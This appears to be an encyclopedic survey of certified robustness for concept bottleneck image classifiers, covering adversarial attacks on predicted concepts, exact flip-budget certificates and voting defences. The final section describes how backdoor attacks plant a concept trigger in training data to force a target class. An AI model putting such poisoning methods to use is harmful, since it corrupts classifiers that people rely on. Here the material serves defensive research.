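# Certified robustness of concept bottleneck models to errors in concept predictions

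## Concept bottleneck models and what it means to certify a prediction

A concept bottleneck model is a machine-learning classifier that works in two steps. First, the concept predictor turns an input, such as a photograph of a bird, into a list of attributes that people have names for, such as whether the bird has a striped chest or a white throat. These attributes are called concepts. The label predictor then uses only that list to predict the class, in this case the species. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) gave the design its present form and tested it on bird photographs and on knee x-rays, where the concepts were clinical signs such as bone spurs and the label was the severity of arthritis. Older systems for recognising faces and animals had worked in a similar way, until neural networks that go straight from pixels to label overtook them in accuracy.

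Concept bottleneck models are appealing because a person can read the concepts and see what the label is based on. But concept predictors make mistakes, and a wrong concept can lead to a wrong label. Certified robustness to concept errors guards against part of this problem with a proof that the label would be the same even if some number of the concepts were wrong.

### From photograph to label

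Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, built a small model that distinguishes Le Conte's sparrows from Savannah sparrows. It uses six concepts: warm-coloured eyebrow, warm-coloured chest, plain sides, crested head, white throat and striped chest. In their illustration, the concept predictor misses the striped chest, and the model predicts the wrong species. A user then switches "striped chest" on, and the label predictor runs again on the corrected concepts and predicts the right species.

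The concept predictor g maps an image x to a vector ĉ = g(x) of K concept values (six for the sparrows), and the label predictor f maps that vector to a label ŷ = f(ĉ). The vector is hard if every entry is 0 or 1, and soft if the entries are scores or probabilities. In most of their bird models, Koh and colleagues passed on soft values, the raw scores (logits) that a sigmoid function would convert to probabilities. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a hard alternative in which the concept predictor outputs a probability for each concept, and the model draws a 1 with that probability or a 0 otherwise and passes only the draw to the label predictor.

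The difference matters for proofs because errors in hard concepts can be counted as flips, where one concept changes from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. A soft score can change the label by falling from 0.9 to 0.6, without crossing 0.5, so counting flips misses some errors. Soft scores can also carry information about the label beyond what the named concepts mean, a problem known as leakage. However, when *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) replaced predicted concepts with true ones, group by group, the hard models started with far lower accuracy than the paper's own models and gained little from the first few corrections. The soft, jointly trained models lost accuracy midway through the corrections, which the paper attributes to leakage.

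### Training the two parts

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training, all of which need images annotated with both concepts and labels. In independent training, g learns to predict the annotated concepts from images while f learns to predict labels from the annotated concepts, so f meets imperfect concepts only once the model is in use. Sequential training fits g first and then fits f on g's actual outputs, errors included. Joint training fits both at once by minimising, over all training images,

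Σ [ L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(x), cⱼ) ]

where L_Y penalises wrong labels, L_C penalises wrong concepts, and the constant λ sets how much concept errors count. As λ shrinks towards zero the model turns into an ordinary network with no incentive to respect the concepts. As λ grows it approaches the sequential model.

In classifying photographs of 200 bird species, the label error was 24.0% with independent training, 24.3% with sequential and 19.9% with joint, against 17.5% for a standard network. The bottleneck models used 112 concepts, and their average error per concept was 3.1% to 3.4%, or between three and four wrong concepts per photograph.

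*Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) describes a trade-off between joint and independent training. Joint training often gives the best accuracy because the labels help to shape the concepts, but this also means the concepts can stop matching their names. Independent training keeps the concepts closest to their human meanings, but f is trained on clean concepts and later receives noisy ones. Independent training does not teach f to tolerate wrong concepts, so any tolerance it has is a by-product that has to be measured or proved afterwards.

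Most image collections have no concept annotations, so *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) adds the bottleneck to a trained network and freezes that network's weights. For each concept, it fits a linear boundary between the embeddings (the network's internal representations) of images that show the concept and those of images that do not. Fifty pairs of images per concept were enough. The direction perpendicular to the boundary represents the concept, and projecting a new image's embedding onto it gives a soft concept score. If there are no example images, CLIP, a model with matching encoders for images and text, can supply the direction from the concept's name. A sparse linear label predictor then learns to map the scores to classes.

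On the bird data, accuracy fell slightly, from 61.2% for the original network to 58.8%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 everyday categories, it fell much more, from 70.1% to 52.0%. A hybrid version recovers most of that loss by adding a direct path from the embedding to the label. However, proofs about concept errors assume that the label depends only on the concepts, and this is no longer true in the hybrid.

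Good accuracy is weak evidence that a post-hoc concept means what its name suggests. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) replaced the learned directions with random ones and still got competitive accuracy. Enough random projections together preserve the embedding, so the label predictor can in effect reconstruct it. The architecture has many other variants, and the survey *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) describes the field's methodological choices as fragmented. The proofs depend mainly on two of those choices: whether the concepts are hard or soft, and how complicated f is.

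### Intervening on a concept

Switching "striped chest" on by hand is an intervention. With hard concepts, it is a deliberate concept flip. Logits have no obvious "true" value to enter, so Koh and colleagues set the score to the 5th percentile of its training values for an absent concept and to the 95th for a present one. An intervention changes only the value inside the model. The model was not designed to predict whether giving a real bird a striped chest would make it a different species.

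Users do not reliably correct wrong concepts, which adds to the need for proofs. In the sparrow study by Bogani and colleagues, 86 participants could edit the concepts. They classified 88% of birds correctly on trials where they intervened, against 79% where they did not. But 30 of them never changed a concept, and overall participants changed a concept only 33% of the time when the model had it wrong (and 5% of the time when the model had it right), even though there were six well-defined concepts and the researchers had checked that every one was visible in the photographs.

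### What a certificate is

The Hamming distance between two binary vectors, written d_H, is the number of positions in which they differ. A certificate of radius r at a hard concept vector ĉ is a proof that

f(c′) = f(ĉ) for every c′ in {0,1}ᴷ with d_H(c′, ĉ) ≤ r.

The certified radius at an input is the largest r for which a given method proves that flipping any r or fewer concept predictions does not change the label. A flip budget is the number of flips the guarantee must withstand, and an input passes if its certified radius is at least the budget.

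In the sparrow example, the predicted vector and the corrected one differ in a single position and receive different labels, so neither can have a valid certificate of radius 1. With six concepts, radius 1 covers seven vectors (the original and its six single flips), and radius 2 covers 22 of the 64 possible vectors. With 112 concepts, radius 3 already covers 234,249 vectors, and the proof has to hold for all of them.

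Suppose that at most r of the predicted concepts are wrong. Then the true concept vector lies within distance r of the predicted one, so a certificate of radius r implies that the model would give the same label if every concept were correct. It also implies that a user who corrects r or fewer concepts cannot change the label, even if that label is wrong.

### Surviving attacks, being certified, being correct

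A common way to test robustness is to attack the model by searching for a small change that alters the label. If an attack changes the label with three flips, the true radius is at most two. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, point out that a failed search shows only that this particular attack found nothing, and that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had looked sound. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of certification methods, describe attacks as approaching the true robustness from above and certificates as approaching it from below.

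A certificate bounds the distance to the nearest input with a different predicted class, but the original prediction may be wrong. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) stress this in *Position*, which argues that certified robustness does not yet amount to security. Their example is a classifier that gives every input the same label, so every prediction can be certified even though the classifier is useless. If a concept bottleneck model predicts a wrong label with a certified radius of 2, a user cannot repair it by correcting one or two concepts.

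A missing certificate does not prove that an input is fragile. A certification method is sound if it never certifies an input that is not robust, and complete if it also certifies every input that is. Many practical methods are sound but incomplete. When one of them returns no certificate, either the input is fragile or the method's bounds were too loose to show that it is robust. Li and colleagues note that complete verification of neural networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm for it scales well to large networks in the worst case. Complete verification is easier for concept bottlenecks because f is often tiny; for the bird data, Koh and colleagues used a single linear layer.

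### Guarantees that hold with high probability

A deterministic certificate is a proof in the ordinary sense. Other methods use random sampling, and their guarantees hold with probability at least 1 − α, for a small α chosen in advance. The main example is randomised smoothing, which runs the classifier on many randomly altered copies of the input and returns the most frequent label. It abstains (returns no label) if the samples do not clearly favour one label.

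The probability 1 − α is taken over the method's random sampling, not over possible concept errors. The label survives every concept error within the stated radius unless an unlucky sample has made that radius too large. Cohen and colleagues set α = 0.001, so each input had at most a 0.1% chance of receiving a false radius. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) certifies predictions against concept flips at 95% confidence, on batches of 200 images. That confidence level alone permits up to ten false certificates per batch on average, though the real number may be much lower.

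Cohen and colleagues summarise results on a test set with certified accuracy at radius r, the share of all test inputs that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. If a model gets 80 of 100 images right and 50 of those have a radius of 2 or more, its certified accuracy at radius 2 is 50%. Zhang and colleagues instead report the average certified radius over only the inputs that the model labelled correctly without abstaining. This average is not interchangeable with certified accuracy, because it excludes errors and abstentions and so can be high even when accuracy is low.

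### The two datasets

Experiments on concept flips rely heavily on two image collections. CUB-200-2011 (CUB) holds 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 312 binary attributes per photograph. Each annotation came from a single crowdworker without birding expertise, and workers could disagree about whether a belly was red or rufous. Koh and colleagues reduced this noise by taking a majority vote within each species, so if more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, all crows are labeled as having black wings. They then kept the 112 attributes present in at least ten species.

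The vote gives every species one fixed concept vector, its class description. As Bogani and colleagues note, a bird from a species with a striped breast is therefore labeled as having one even when photographed from behind, so a concept predictor that correctly predicts no visible stripes is marked wrong. Zhang and colleagues use only 15 of the CUB concepts by default, chosen by frequency.

*A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, 2022) introduced RIVAL-10, a dataset of about 26,000 photographs in ten easily distinguished classes: bird, car, cat, deer, dog, equine, frog, plane, ship and truck. Annotators labelled each image separately for 18 attributes, including wheels, wings, horns, mane, hairy, metallic and text, so two trucks can have different concept vectors. Describing a whole class from these labels requires a cut-off. *Concept-based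 Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (2024) counts a concept as relevant to a class if more than 70% of the class's training images have it. For trucks, the relevant concepts are wheels, tall, long, rectangular, metallic and text.

The annotations are imperfect here too. On check images with known answers, the workers' first-pass labels had an average precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.84, and a second pass removed some of the false positives. A linear classifier that receives the annotated attributes instead of predicted concepts still gets about one test example in fifteen wrong (93.3% accuracy).

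## Kinds of concept error and their effect on the label

Suppose a concept bottleneck model usually predicts brown wings for a certain species but predicts black wings in one photograph. The change could have three causes. The concept predictor may have made an error on an unaltered photograph, perhaps because the wing was in shadow. Someone may have altered the pixels to cause the error. Or the bird may really have black wings.

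An unchanged bird is still the same species, so its label should stay the same whether a concept is misread by accident or because of an attack. But if the wings really are black, the label may have to change, because wing colour helps distinguish species.

### When the attribute really changes

In the sparrow example, a striped chest distinguished two species, so a model that gave the same label with or without the stripes would get one of them wrong. A real change in a concept does not always change the correct label, though. Plumage can differ between males, females and young birds of the same species. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which could help a model predict arthritis without being a cause of it. Inducing swelling in a healthy knee would not give it arthritis.

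A certificate applies to concept vectors regardless of what produced them. If a prediction has a certified radius of 2, the label stays the same when the concept predictor mistakes brown wings for black, which is useful protection. But the label also stays the same for an otherwise identical bird that really has black wings, which is a fault if black wings mark a different species.

Changing an attribute in an image often fails to flip the model's concept prediction. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) presents 38,400 realistic generated images of birds from 33 CUB species, each with one attribute replaced, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. People identified the new attribute 94.0% of the time. An independently trained concept bottleneck model with 96.7% concept accuracy on ordinary CUB photographs detected it only 40.8% of the time, and the best model tested detected it 45.7%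 of the time. The independently trained model also still predicted the removed attribute in about half of the images.

Part of this failure is a general tendency to answer "absent". One model never reported a removed attribute, but it found the new one in only 0.4% of images. That does not explain why other models kept reporting blue crowns that were no longer there. Bader and colleagues conclude that the models infer concepts from the species they recognise. For the yellow-crowned blue jay, the model returned exactly the usual blue jay concept vector. (Flips made through an image generator, as in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, also belong with real changes, because the generator draws a different bird.)

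### One mistake can flip several concepts

CUB's 312 attributes fall into 28 groups, such as leg colour and belly pattern, and the values within a group often exclude one another. If the concept predictor mistakes a brown wing for a black one, "brown wing" changes from 1 to 0 and "black wing" from 0 to 1. This single mistake produces a Hamming distance of 2, so a certificate of radius 1 does not cover it.

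If five binary concepts encode wing colour and each bird has exactly one colour, only five of the 32 combinations of values are valid. For a brown wing, flipping any one of the five values gives an invalid combination, with either no wing colour or two. Of the ten ways to flip two values, four give a wing of another colour.

A concept predictor that scores each wing colour separately can output impossible combinations, such as no colour at all, so there is reason to include them in a proof. But including them can make the certified radius misleadingly small. If the label changes when no colour is predicted, the radius is 0, even if swapping one colour for another would never change the label.

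The number of concepts that flip also depends on which concepts researchers kept when preparing the data. If the concept predictor mistakes brown for a colour too rare to be among the 112 concepts, only "brown wing" flips. When Koh and colleagues simulated users correcting the model, the user gave the true wing colour in one answer, so a single correction could also flip more than one concept.

Errors in different groups also occur together. A photograph of a bird from behind hides the colour and pattern of both the breast and the belly. And if a model predicts concepts from the species it has inferred, mistaking one species for another can produce the full set of concepts for the wrong species, so the label predictor receives a vector typical of that species.

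The average number of errors per photograph is not enough to choose a flip budget. An average of four wrong concepts could mean four in every photograph, and a budget of 4 would cover them all. It could also mean twenty in every fifth photograph and none in the rest, in which case a budget of 4 would cover none of the photographs with errors. Guarantees for random errors also depend heavily on how the errors are spread across photographs.

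### How many concepts are wrong

The expected number of wrong concepts per photograph is the average error rate per concept times the number of concepts, 112. This holds even when errors are correlated, because correlation changes how the errors are spread across photographs but not the average number per photograph.

| Model and test on CUB | Error per concept | Expected wrong concepts out of 112 |
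|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues, independent or sequential | 3.4% | 3.8 |
| Koh and colleagues, joint | 3.1% | 3.5 |
| Koh and colleagues, changed backgrounds | 6.9–7.2% | 7.7–8.1 |
| Bader and colleagues, independent, one description per species | 3.3% | 3.7 |
| Bader and colleagues, independent, separate labels per photograph | 14.7% | 16.5 |

To test the effect of changed backgrounds, Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto one kind of scenery for training and a different kind for testing. The number of wrong concepts roughly doubled compared with ordinary photographs, and label error rose from 20–24% to 48–50%. A standard network without a bottleneck had a higher label error, 62.7%.

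The last two rows of the table differ so much because they use different labels. The lower figure comes from a model trained on class descriptions, so it mostly measures how well the model recovers what is typical of a species. Annotators' labels for individual photographs agree with the species majority only 82.5% of the time, so they differ from it on nearly 20 of the 112 concepts in an average photograph. Some of those differences are annotators' mistakes, and others reflect real differences between birds or camera angles. A flip budget of 4 therefore looks reasonable if an error is a difference from the class description, but much too small if it is a difference from the annotator's label for that photograph.

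### What noisy annotations do to the label

Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, studied errors in the annotations from which a model learns. They flipped each binary concept label in the training data independently with a fixed probability, then trained a model with a deep network as concept predictor and a linear label predictor. They also measured how accurate the label became when they replaced every predicted concept with its true value. On CUB, they found:

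| Flipped training annotations | Concept accuracy | Expected wrong concepts out of 112 | Label accuracy | Label accuracy with all concepts corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5% | 3.9 | 74.3% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 9.4 | 50.4% | 95.7% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 16.3 | 4.0% | 53.1% |

The fall from 74.3% to 4.0% does not show what 16 wrong concepts would do to a well-trained label predictor, because 40% noise also badly damages the label predictor, which gets almost half of the labels wrong even when every concept is right. The 20% row is better evidence. The label predictor still works well on correct concepts at that noise level, so most of the loss of 24 percentage points must come from the additional wrong concepts. Adding errors to the class labels as well made little difference, which also suggests that the wrong concepts are the main problem.

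Even without added noise, wrong concepts account for most of the label errors, since correcting them all raised accuracy from 74.3% to 99.8%. The corrected vector is the class description, which nearly determines the species. The gain depends heavily on which concepts the user corrects. Correcting five at random raised accuracy only to 75.6%, because five random concepts include on average only 0.17 wrong ones. Correcting the five concepts the predictor was least certain about raised it to 81.8%, and correcting the ten least certain raised it to 87.0%.

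Noise also reduced accuracy much more for some concepts than for others. Park and colleagues call a concept susceptible if its accuracy falls by more than the average, and about 23% of concepts qualified. At 40% noise, the concept predictor was right about susceptible concepts only 39.6% of the time, against 98.6% for the others. Park and colleagues suggest that susceptible concepts are more ambiguous. Another possibility is that these concepts are mostly the attributes a bird has, and that noise pushes the concept predictor towards predicting "absent". Roughly a fifth of the entries in the class descriptions are 1s, which is close to the share of concepts that are susceptible.

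Whatever their cause, the errors tend to affect the concepts that most influence the label. For 189 of the 200 species, the five most influential concepts were all susceptible. Average concept accuracy can hide most of the resulting loss in label accuracy. On AwA2, a dataset of animal photographs, concept accuracy fell by only about three points at 40% noise, from 78.5% to 75.3%, while label accuracy fell from 86.5% to 41.9%.

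In the experiment closest to a flip budget, Park and colleagues set randomly chosen concepts to wrong values at test time, with no attack or retraining. The model trained on clean annotations lost only a little accuracy when a few concepts were wrong, while models trained on noisy annotations were much more fragile. But random flips mostly hit concepts that matter little for the species in question, and a certificate must also hold for the worst flips.

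### Attacks on concepts and attacks on labels

Early research on deliberate attacks seemed to disagree about whether bottlenecks make models more robust. In *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022) altered images so that the predicted concepts changed but the label stayed the same. In one example, the model predicts large bone spurs from an altered knee x-ray, while its prediction of arthritis severity is unchanged. A doctor who trusted the predicted concepts might then treat a problem that does not exist.

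The attacks targeted images from a random sample of 500 per dataset, excluding those with a wrong label or very poor concept predictions. On CUB, attacks aimed at one concept at a time erased 56% to 66% of the concepts the model had reported as present, depending on how the model was trained. A broader attack removed some concepts and added others, reducing the overlap between the sets reported before and after it (shared concepts divided by all concepts in either set) to between 0.20 and 0.25. If the model reports 22 concepts as present before the attack and 22 after it, an overlap of 0.20 means about 29 concept predictions flipped.

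The result with 29 flips shows only that some distant concept vectors share the original label, because the attack searched specifically for changes that kept the label. Flipping a single concept might still change the label.

Training on attacked images reduced successful erasures to 23%, but the defended model got 18% of concepts wrong on ordinary CUB photographs, or about 20 out of 112. The undefended models in the same experiments already had error rates of 7% to 13%, well above those of Koh and colleagues' models.

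Rasheed, Abdelhamid and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of Conceptual Bottlenecks on Adversarial Robustness*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They attacked the label directly and measured how often it was still correct. On CUB, at the attack strength they highlight (each pixel changed by at most 0.005), a sequentially trained bottleneck model was 10.7 percentage points more accurate than a standard network and 9.0 points more accurate than a jointly trained bottleneck.

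These results are compatible because an image can keep its label while its predicted concepts become nonsense. Sinha and colleagues measured whether the concepts stayed the same under attacks that had to leave the label unchanged, while Rasheed and colleagues measured the label and not the concepts. Zhang and colleagues similarly attribute the disagreement to a confusion between class robustness and concept robustness. The attacks also differed in strength. Sinha and colleagues limited changes to 0.2 per pixel on CUB, although the two groups may have scaled their pixels differently.

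The advantage Rasheed and colleagues found was limited, even for labels. The standard network was more accurate on unaltered CUB photographs and under the weakest attacks. When they trained all the models on attacked images, the standard network did better by about 9%.

They also offer a mathematical argument that a bottleneck must make the label less sensitive to small changes in the image, because it filters out irrelevant details. But the argument assumes that the concept predictor does this filtering, which is what it needs to prove. In their experiments, the standard network had the same layers as the bottleneck models and differed only in training, so the architecture alone cannot explain the gain.

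### Does SPECTRA make concepts harder to attack?

An attacker might also change the concept values directly instead of changing the image. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) treats these as separate types of perturbation. In *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, Sridhar (2026) measured how large a change to the concept values must be to change the label, and proposed a training method, SPECTRA, to increase that minimum size. The experiments used 15 CUB species, all 312 attributes as soft concepts between 0 and 1, and a linear label predictor.

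The size of a change here is its Euclidean length. Flipping one concept from 0 to 1 has length 1, flipping four has length 2, and flipping all 312 has length √312, or about 17.7. For the ordinary model, the smallest change that altered the label had an average length of 0.46. This is less than half the length of one flip, so the label could change without any concept crossing 0.5.

The abstract reports that SPECTRA increased the smallest change from 0.46 to over 4,200 while keeping accuracy within 2.2% of the original, but these two results come from different models. At the recommended strength of SPECTRA, the smallest change grew to 14.3 and accuracy fell from 72.2% to 70.2%. A stronger setting increased the smallest change to 4,250, with an accuracy of 61.6%. At still higher strengths, the reported length of this change passed 49 million and accuracy dropped to 54.9%.

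The smallest change to a bird's concept vector that alters its label cannot have a length of 4,250. Every concept lies between 0 and 1, so no two concept vectors can be more than 17.7 apart. If the model gives any other concept vector a different label, moving to that vector changes the bird's label, and the move is at most 17.7 long. The only exception would be a model that gave every vector the same label, and such a model could hardly be right 61.6% of the time on 15 species.

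The formula behind the attack probably explains the huge numbers. For a linear label predictor, the distance from a concept vector to the boundary between classes y and t is

(score of y − score of t) / ‖w_y − w_t‖

where w_y and w_t are the weights that the two classes give to the concepts. If the weights become nearly identical, the denominator approaches zero and the distance explodes. The boundary between those two classes then lies far outside the range of possible concepts, but boundaries with other classes may still be close. SPECTRA rewards the model during training for large values of this kind, so the model can do well by making the weights of different classes more alike. The steep loss of accuracy at high strengths fits this explanation.

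Even the smaller figure of 14.3 is hard to believe, because it corresponds to completely flipping about 204 of the 312 concepts. If a bird has roughly one attribute from each of the 28 groups, two birds differ in at most about 56 concepts, which is a length of 7.5. A change of about that length or less would therefore be enough to change the label of any correctly classified bird, by replacing its concepts with those of a correctly classified bird of another species.

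The jump from 0.46 to over 4,200 comes from a broken measurement, so it is not evidence of robustness. The improvement may be real at lower strengths, where the reported length rose to 1.97 with an accuracy of 70.7%. If the smallest change that altered the label for some bird had a length of 1.97, no three complete flips, which have a length of 1.73, could change that bird's label, but four might.

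## Exact flip budgets for simple label predictors

Flipping a hard concept always gives another vector of 0s and 1s, so a radius counted in flips, unlike the distances reported for SPECTRA, never extends outside the range of possible concept values. If the label predictor is also linear, as Sridhar's was, a short calculation gives the certified radius exactly, without random sampling.

### Sorting the flips

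A linear label predictor gives each class y a score

s_y(c) = b_y + Σⱼ w_yj cⱼ

where w_yj is the weight that class y gives to concept j, and b_y is a constant. The class with the highest score becomes the label. If y is the predicted class and t is a rival, the margin between them is

m_t = s_y(ĉ) − s_t(ĉ).

Flipping concept j from 1 to 0 removes w_yj from y's score and w_tj from t's score, so the margin falls by d_j = w_yj − w_tj. Flipping it from 0 to 1 adds those weights, so the margin falls by d_j = w_tj − w_yj. If d_j is negative, the flip increases y's lead.

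Because a score is a sum, d_j is the same whichever other concepts have flipped. Flipping several concepts therefore lowers the margin by the sum of their d_j values, and the most damaging set of r flips consists of the concepts with the r largest values. If flipping those leaves the margin over the rival above zero, so does any other set of r flips.

The procedure is to sort the d_j values and add them up from the largest until the total reaches the margin. If that takes k flips, the label is safe from this rival under any k − 1 flips (counting a tie as a loss). If the positive values sum to less than the margin, the rival cannot win however many concepts are wrong. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) gives essentially this rule for binary classifiers.

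With more than two classes, the calculation runs once for each rival, and the smallest answer is the certified radius. A third class might overtake both y and t, but this doesn't matter because y has still lost its place. The runner-up isn't always the rival that needs the fewest flips. A class that trails by 4.0 can overtake y after a single flip that takes 4.5 from its margin, while a class that trails by 3.2 may need more flips.

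For 200 bird species and 112 concepts, this requires computing 22,288 values of d_j and sorting 199 short lists, which takes far less computation than running the concept predictor on the photograph. The method is sound and complete. It also identifies a smallest set of flips that would change the label, so a user with time to check only a few concepts knows where to start.

### A six-concept example

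Suppose a model chooses between two classes, all six concepts are 1, and the predicted class leads by 3.2. Flipping each of the first five concepts reduces the lead by 2.0, 1.5, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5, respectively. Flipping the sixth increases the lead by 0.5 because that concept is evidence for the other class.

The most damaging single flip reduces the margin to 1.2, so no single mistake can change the label. The first two flips together reduce the margin by 3.5, more than the original 3.2, so the rival label wins. The certified radius is therefore exactly 1.

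Only one of the 15 possible pairs of flips changes the label, because the next worst pair takes 3.0 and leaves a margin of 0.2. Among the 20 possible sets of three flips, five change it. So two random mistakes would usually do no harm here, but a certificate of radius 2 has to cover the one bad pair. (Randomised smoothing, the method that Zhang and colleagues use, certifies the smoothed classifier instead, so its radius for the same weights can differ.)

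### Swapped attributes and soft scores

A linear label predictor also makes it easy to count misread attributes, such as a brown wing mistaken for a black one, instead of single flips. For each group of mutually exclusive concepts, such as wing colours, the effect of a swap is the sum of the two d_j values involved. Sorting the groups by their most damaging swap gives the exact number of attributes the model can misread without changing the label. This holds only if the concept predictor always outputs exactly one value per group.

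The sorting method also extends to soft concepts between 0 and 1. The worst value for an altered concept is always 0 or 1, whichever is worse for the predicted class, so d_j becomes the loss from moving the current score to that extreme. The resulting radius is the number of concepts that can take any value while the others keep their exact scores. Requiring the other scores to stay exact is a strong condition because errors in soft scores usually affect many concepts slightly.

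Raw logits, which Koh and colleagues used in most of their bird models, are unbounded. A single extreme logit could outweigh all the other concepts, so the radius is 0 whenever the predicted class and some rival class have different weights for at least one concept.

### Checking every vector

If the label predictor is not linear, the simplest exact method is to try every combination of concept values. The 15 CUB concepts that Zhang and colleagues use give 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible vectors. However complicated the label predictor is, a computer can run it on each vector once, store the labels, and use them to look up the exact radius for every photograph in the test set. RIVAL-10's 18 attributes give 262,144 vectors, which are also easy to enumerate.

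At a million vectors per second, a full table would take about 18 minutes for 30 concepts and nearly 13 days for 40. For 112 concepts, it would need about 5 × 10³³ vectors, which is infeasible. A search can instead start from one predicted vector and try all single flips, then all pairs, and so on, until the label changes. This takes longer for more robust predictions.

| Number of flips out of 112 | Ways to choose them | Time at a million per second |
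|---|---|---|
| 3 | 227,920 | 0.2 seconds |
| 4 | 6,210,820 | 6 seconds |
| 5 | 134,153,712 | 2 minutes |
| 6 | 2,392,407,864 | 40 minutes |
| 7 | 36,227,890,512 | 10 hours |
| 8 | 475,491,062,970 | 5.5 days |

These times are for one photograph. Enumeration can handle a budget of four flips, about the average number of errors that Koh and colleagues' models made on ordinary photographs. At eight flips, about the average when the backgrounds were changed, enumeration is infeasible for a whole test set on one machine. Faster hardware raises the feasible budget only slightly, because each additional flip in this range multiplies the work by between 13 and 27.

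### Trees, forests and small networks

An exact method for a single decision tree takes about as much computation as sorting. A tree tests one concept at each node and follows the matching branch until it reaches a leaf, which holds a label. Barceló and colleagues work from the leaves upwards, computing for each node the fewest flips needed to get from there to a label other than the current prediction. A leaf gets 0 if its label differs from the current prediction and infinity otherwise. At any other node, following the branch that matches the predicted concept adds no flips and taking the other branch adds one, so the node gets the smaller of the two totals. The certified radius is the number at the root minus one. The method requires that no path tests the same concept twice, since otherwise it could count the same flip twice or combine contradictory values.

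Random forests, in which many trees vote on the label, are harder because a flip can affect several trees at once. In *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI*, Ji and Darwiche (2026) convert the forest into one logical circuit per class. Each circuit is true for exactly the inputs that receive its class. They then transform the circuits so that a program can quickly find the smallest number of changes that alters a decision. A change from one category to another, such as brown to black, counts as one change.

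Ji and Darwiche tested forests of 9 to 100 shallow trees on 19 datasets with at most 34 features. The slowest conversion took about 53 minutes per class, for a forest of only 25 trees with 13 features. Each forest is converted only once, and finding all the shortest ways to change a decision then took less than four seconds on average on every dataset. The decisions were fragile. Changing one took between 1.00 and 1.90 feature changes on average, so the average certified radius was below 1 on every dataset. However, the features were not concepts, and many were continuous measurements divided into intervals, so a single feature change can be a large change in the measurement.

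Neural networks are as hard to certify against flips as against other changes. Barceló and colleagues prove that deciding whether k flips can change the label is NP-complete for networks with ReLU units, the most common kind, even with only a few layers. In practice, one can give a general-purpose solver one binary variable per concept, a limit on the number of flips, the network's equations, and the condition that a rival class scores at least as high as the predicted class. Any solution is a set of flips that changes the label or at least produces a tie. A proof that no solution exists for any rival is a certificate. If the solver runs out of time first, the result is inconclusive.

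Networks whose internal signals are all 0 or 1 are easier to analyse. Each neuron is then a small linear classifier with binary inputs, and Darwiche's *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023) describes how to convert each neuron into a logical circuit and connect the circuits. This has worked for networks with hundreds of inputs, so 112 concepts may not be too many. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) uses such circuits to analyse the smallest number of flips that changes a decision, which is one more than the certified radius. *BDD4BNN* (2021) uses a related representation, decision diagrams, and searches step by step for the largest Hamming distance within which a binarized network remains robust. These methods require the designer to choose a binarized network as the label predictor, and a linear predictor is simpler to certify.

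### Certifying by vote

Designers can also build a label predictor that takes little extra computation to certify. They split the concepts into separate groups, train one label predictor on each group, and take the most common answer as the label. Each concept belongs to only one group, so one flip can change at most one vote. If seven groups vote 6 to 1, two flips can reduce the result to 4 to 3, and the label stays the same. A third flip could make it 3 to 4 and change the label.

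Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, prove the general rule for models that split their input features in this way. If the winning class has N_y votes and the runner-up N_t, the certified radius is

⌊(N_y − N_t − a) / 2⌋

where a is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down. The division by two is there because a changed vote can both take one from the winner and give one to the runner-up.

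The rule works for any kind of predictor, and for soft concepts too, since even a large change in one score affects only one vote. It also covers errors in the training data. If an attacker corrupts the "striped chest" annotations throughout the training set, only the predictor that uses "striped chest" learns from them. The sorting method doesn't cover these errors because it takes the trained weights as given.

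The disadvantage is that each predictor uses only part of the evidence. Hammoudeh and Lowd's weather dataset has 128 features, close to CUB's 112 concepts, although the task was to predict a temperature to within 3°C. When they tuned the model for the largest median radius, it achieved a radius of 4 features and was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a version with a median radius of 1.

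The number of bird species also limits the number of groups. A predictor that receives five hard concepts can distinguish at most 2⁵ = 32 cases, so it cannot vote correctly for all 200 species. It would need at least eight concepts, so 112 concepts can form at most 14 groups. Even a unanimous vote of 14 to 0 would certify no more than seven flips, and similar species are likely to lower the limit well below that.

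With so many species, the votes may also be spread across several of them. If seven groups vote 3, 2, 1 and 1 for four species, the rule cannot certify even one flip. Hammoudeh and Lowd add a run-off in which every predictor chooses between the two leading classes according to its own scores, so predictors that voted for other classes also count. The certificate must then also guarantee that flips cannot push the winner out of the top two. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, the run-off increased the median radius from 11 pixels to 13.

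### ConceptGuard

*Guarding the Gate* (Lai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) applies voting to concept bottleneck models in a defence called ConceptGuard, which is meant to stop backdoor attacks on concept annotations. In such an attack, someone picks a set of concepts as a trigger, sets them to fixed values in a small share of the training examples, and changes the class label of those examples to a target class. The model learns to predict the target class whenever the trigger appears and otherwise behaves normally.

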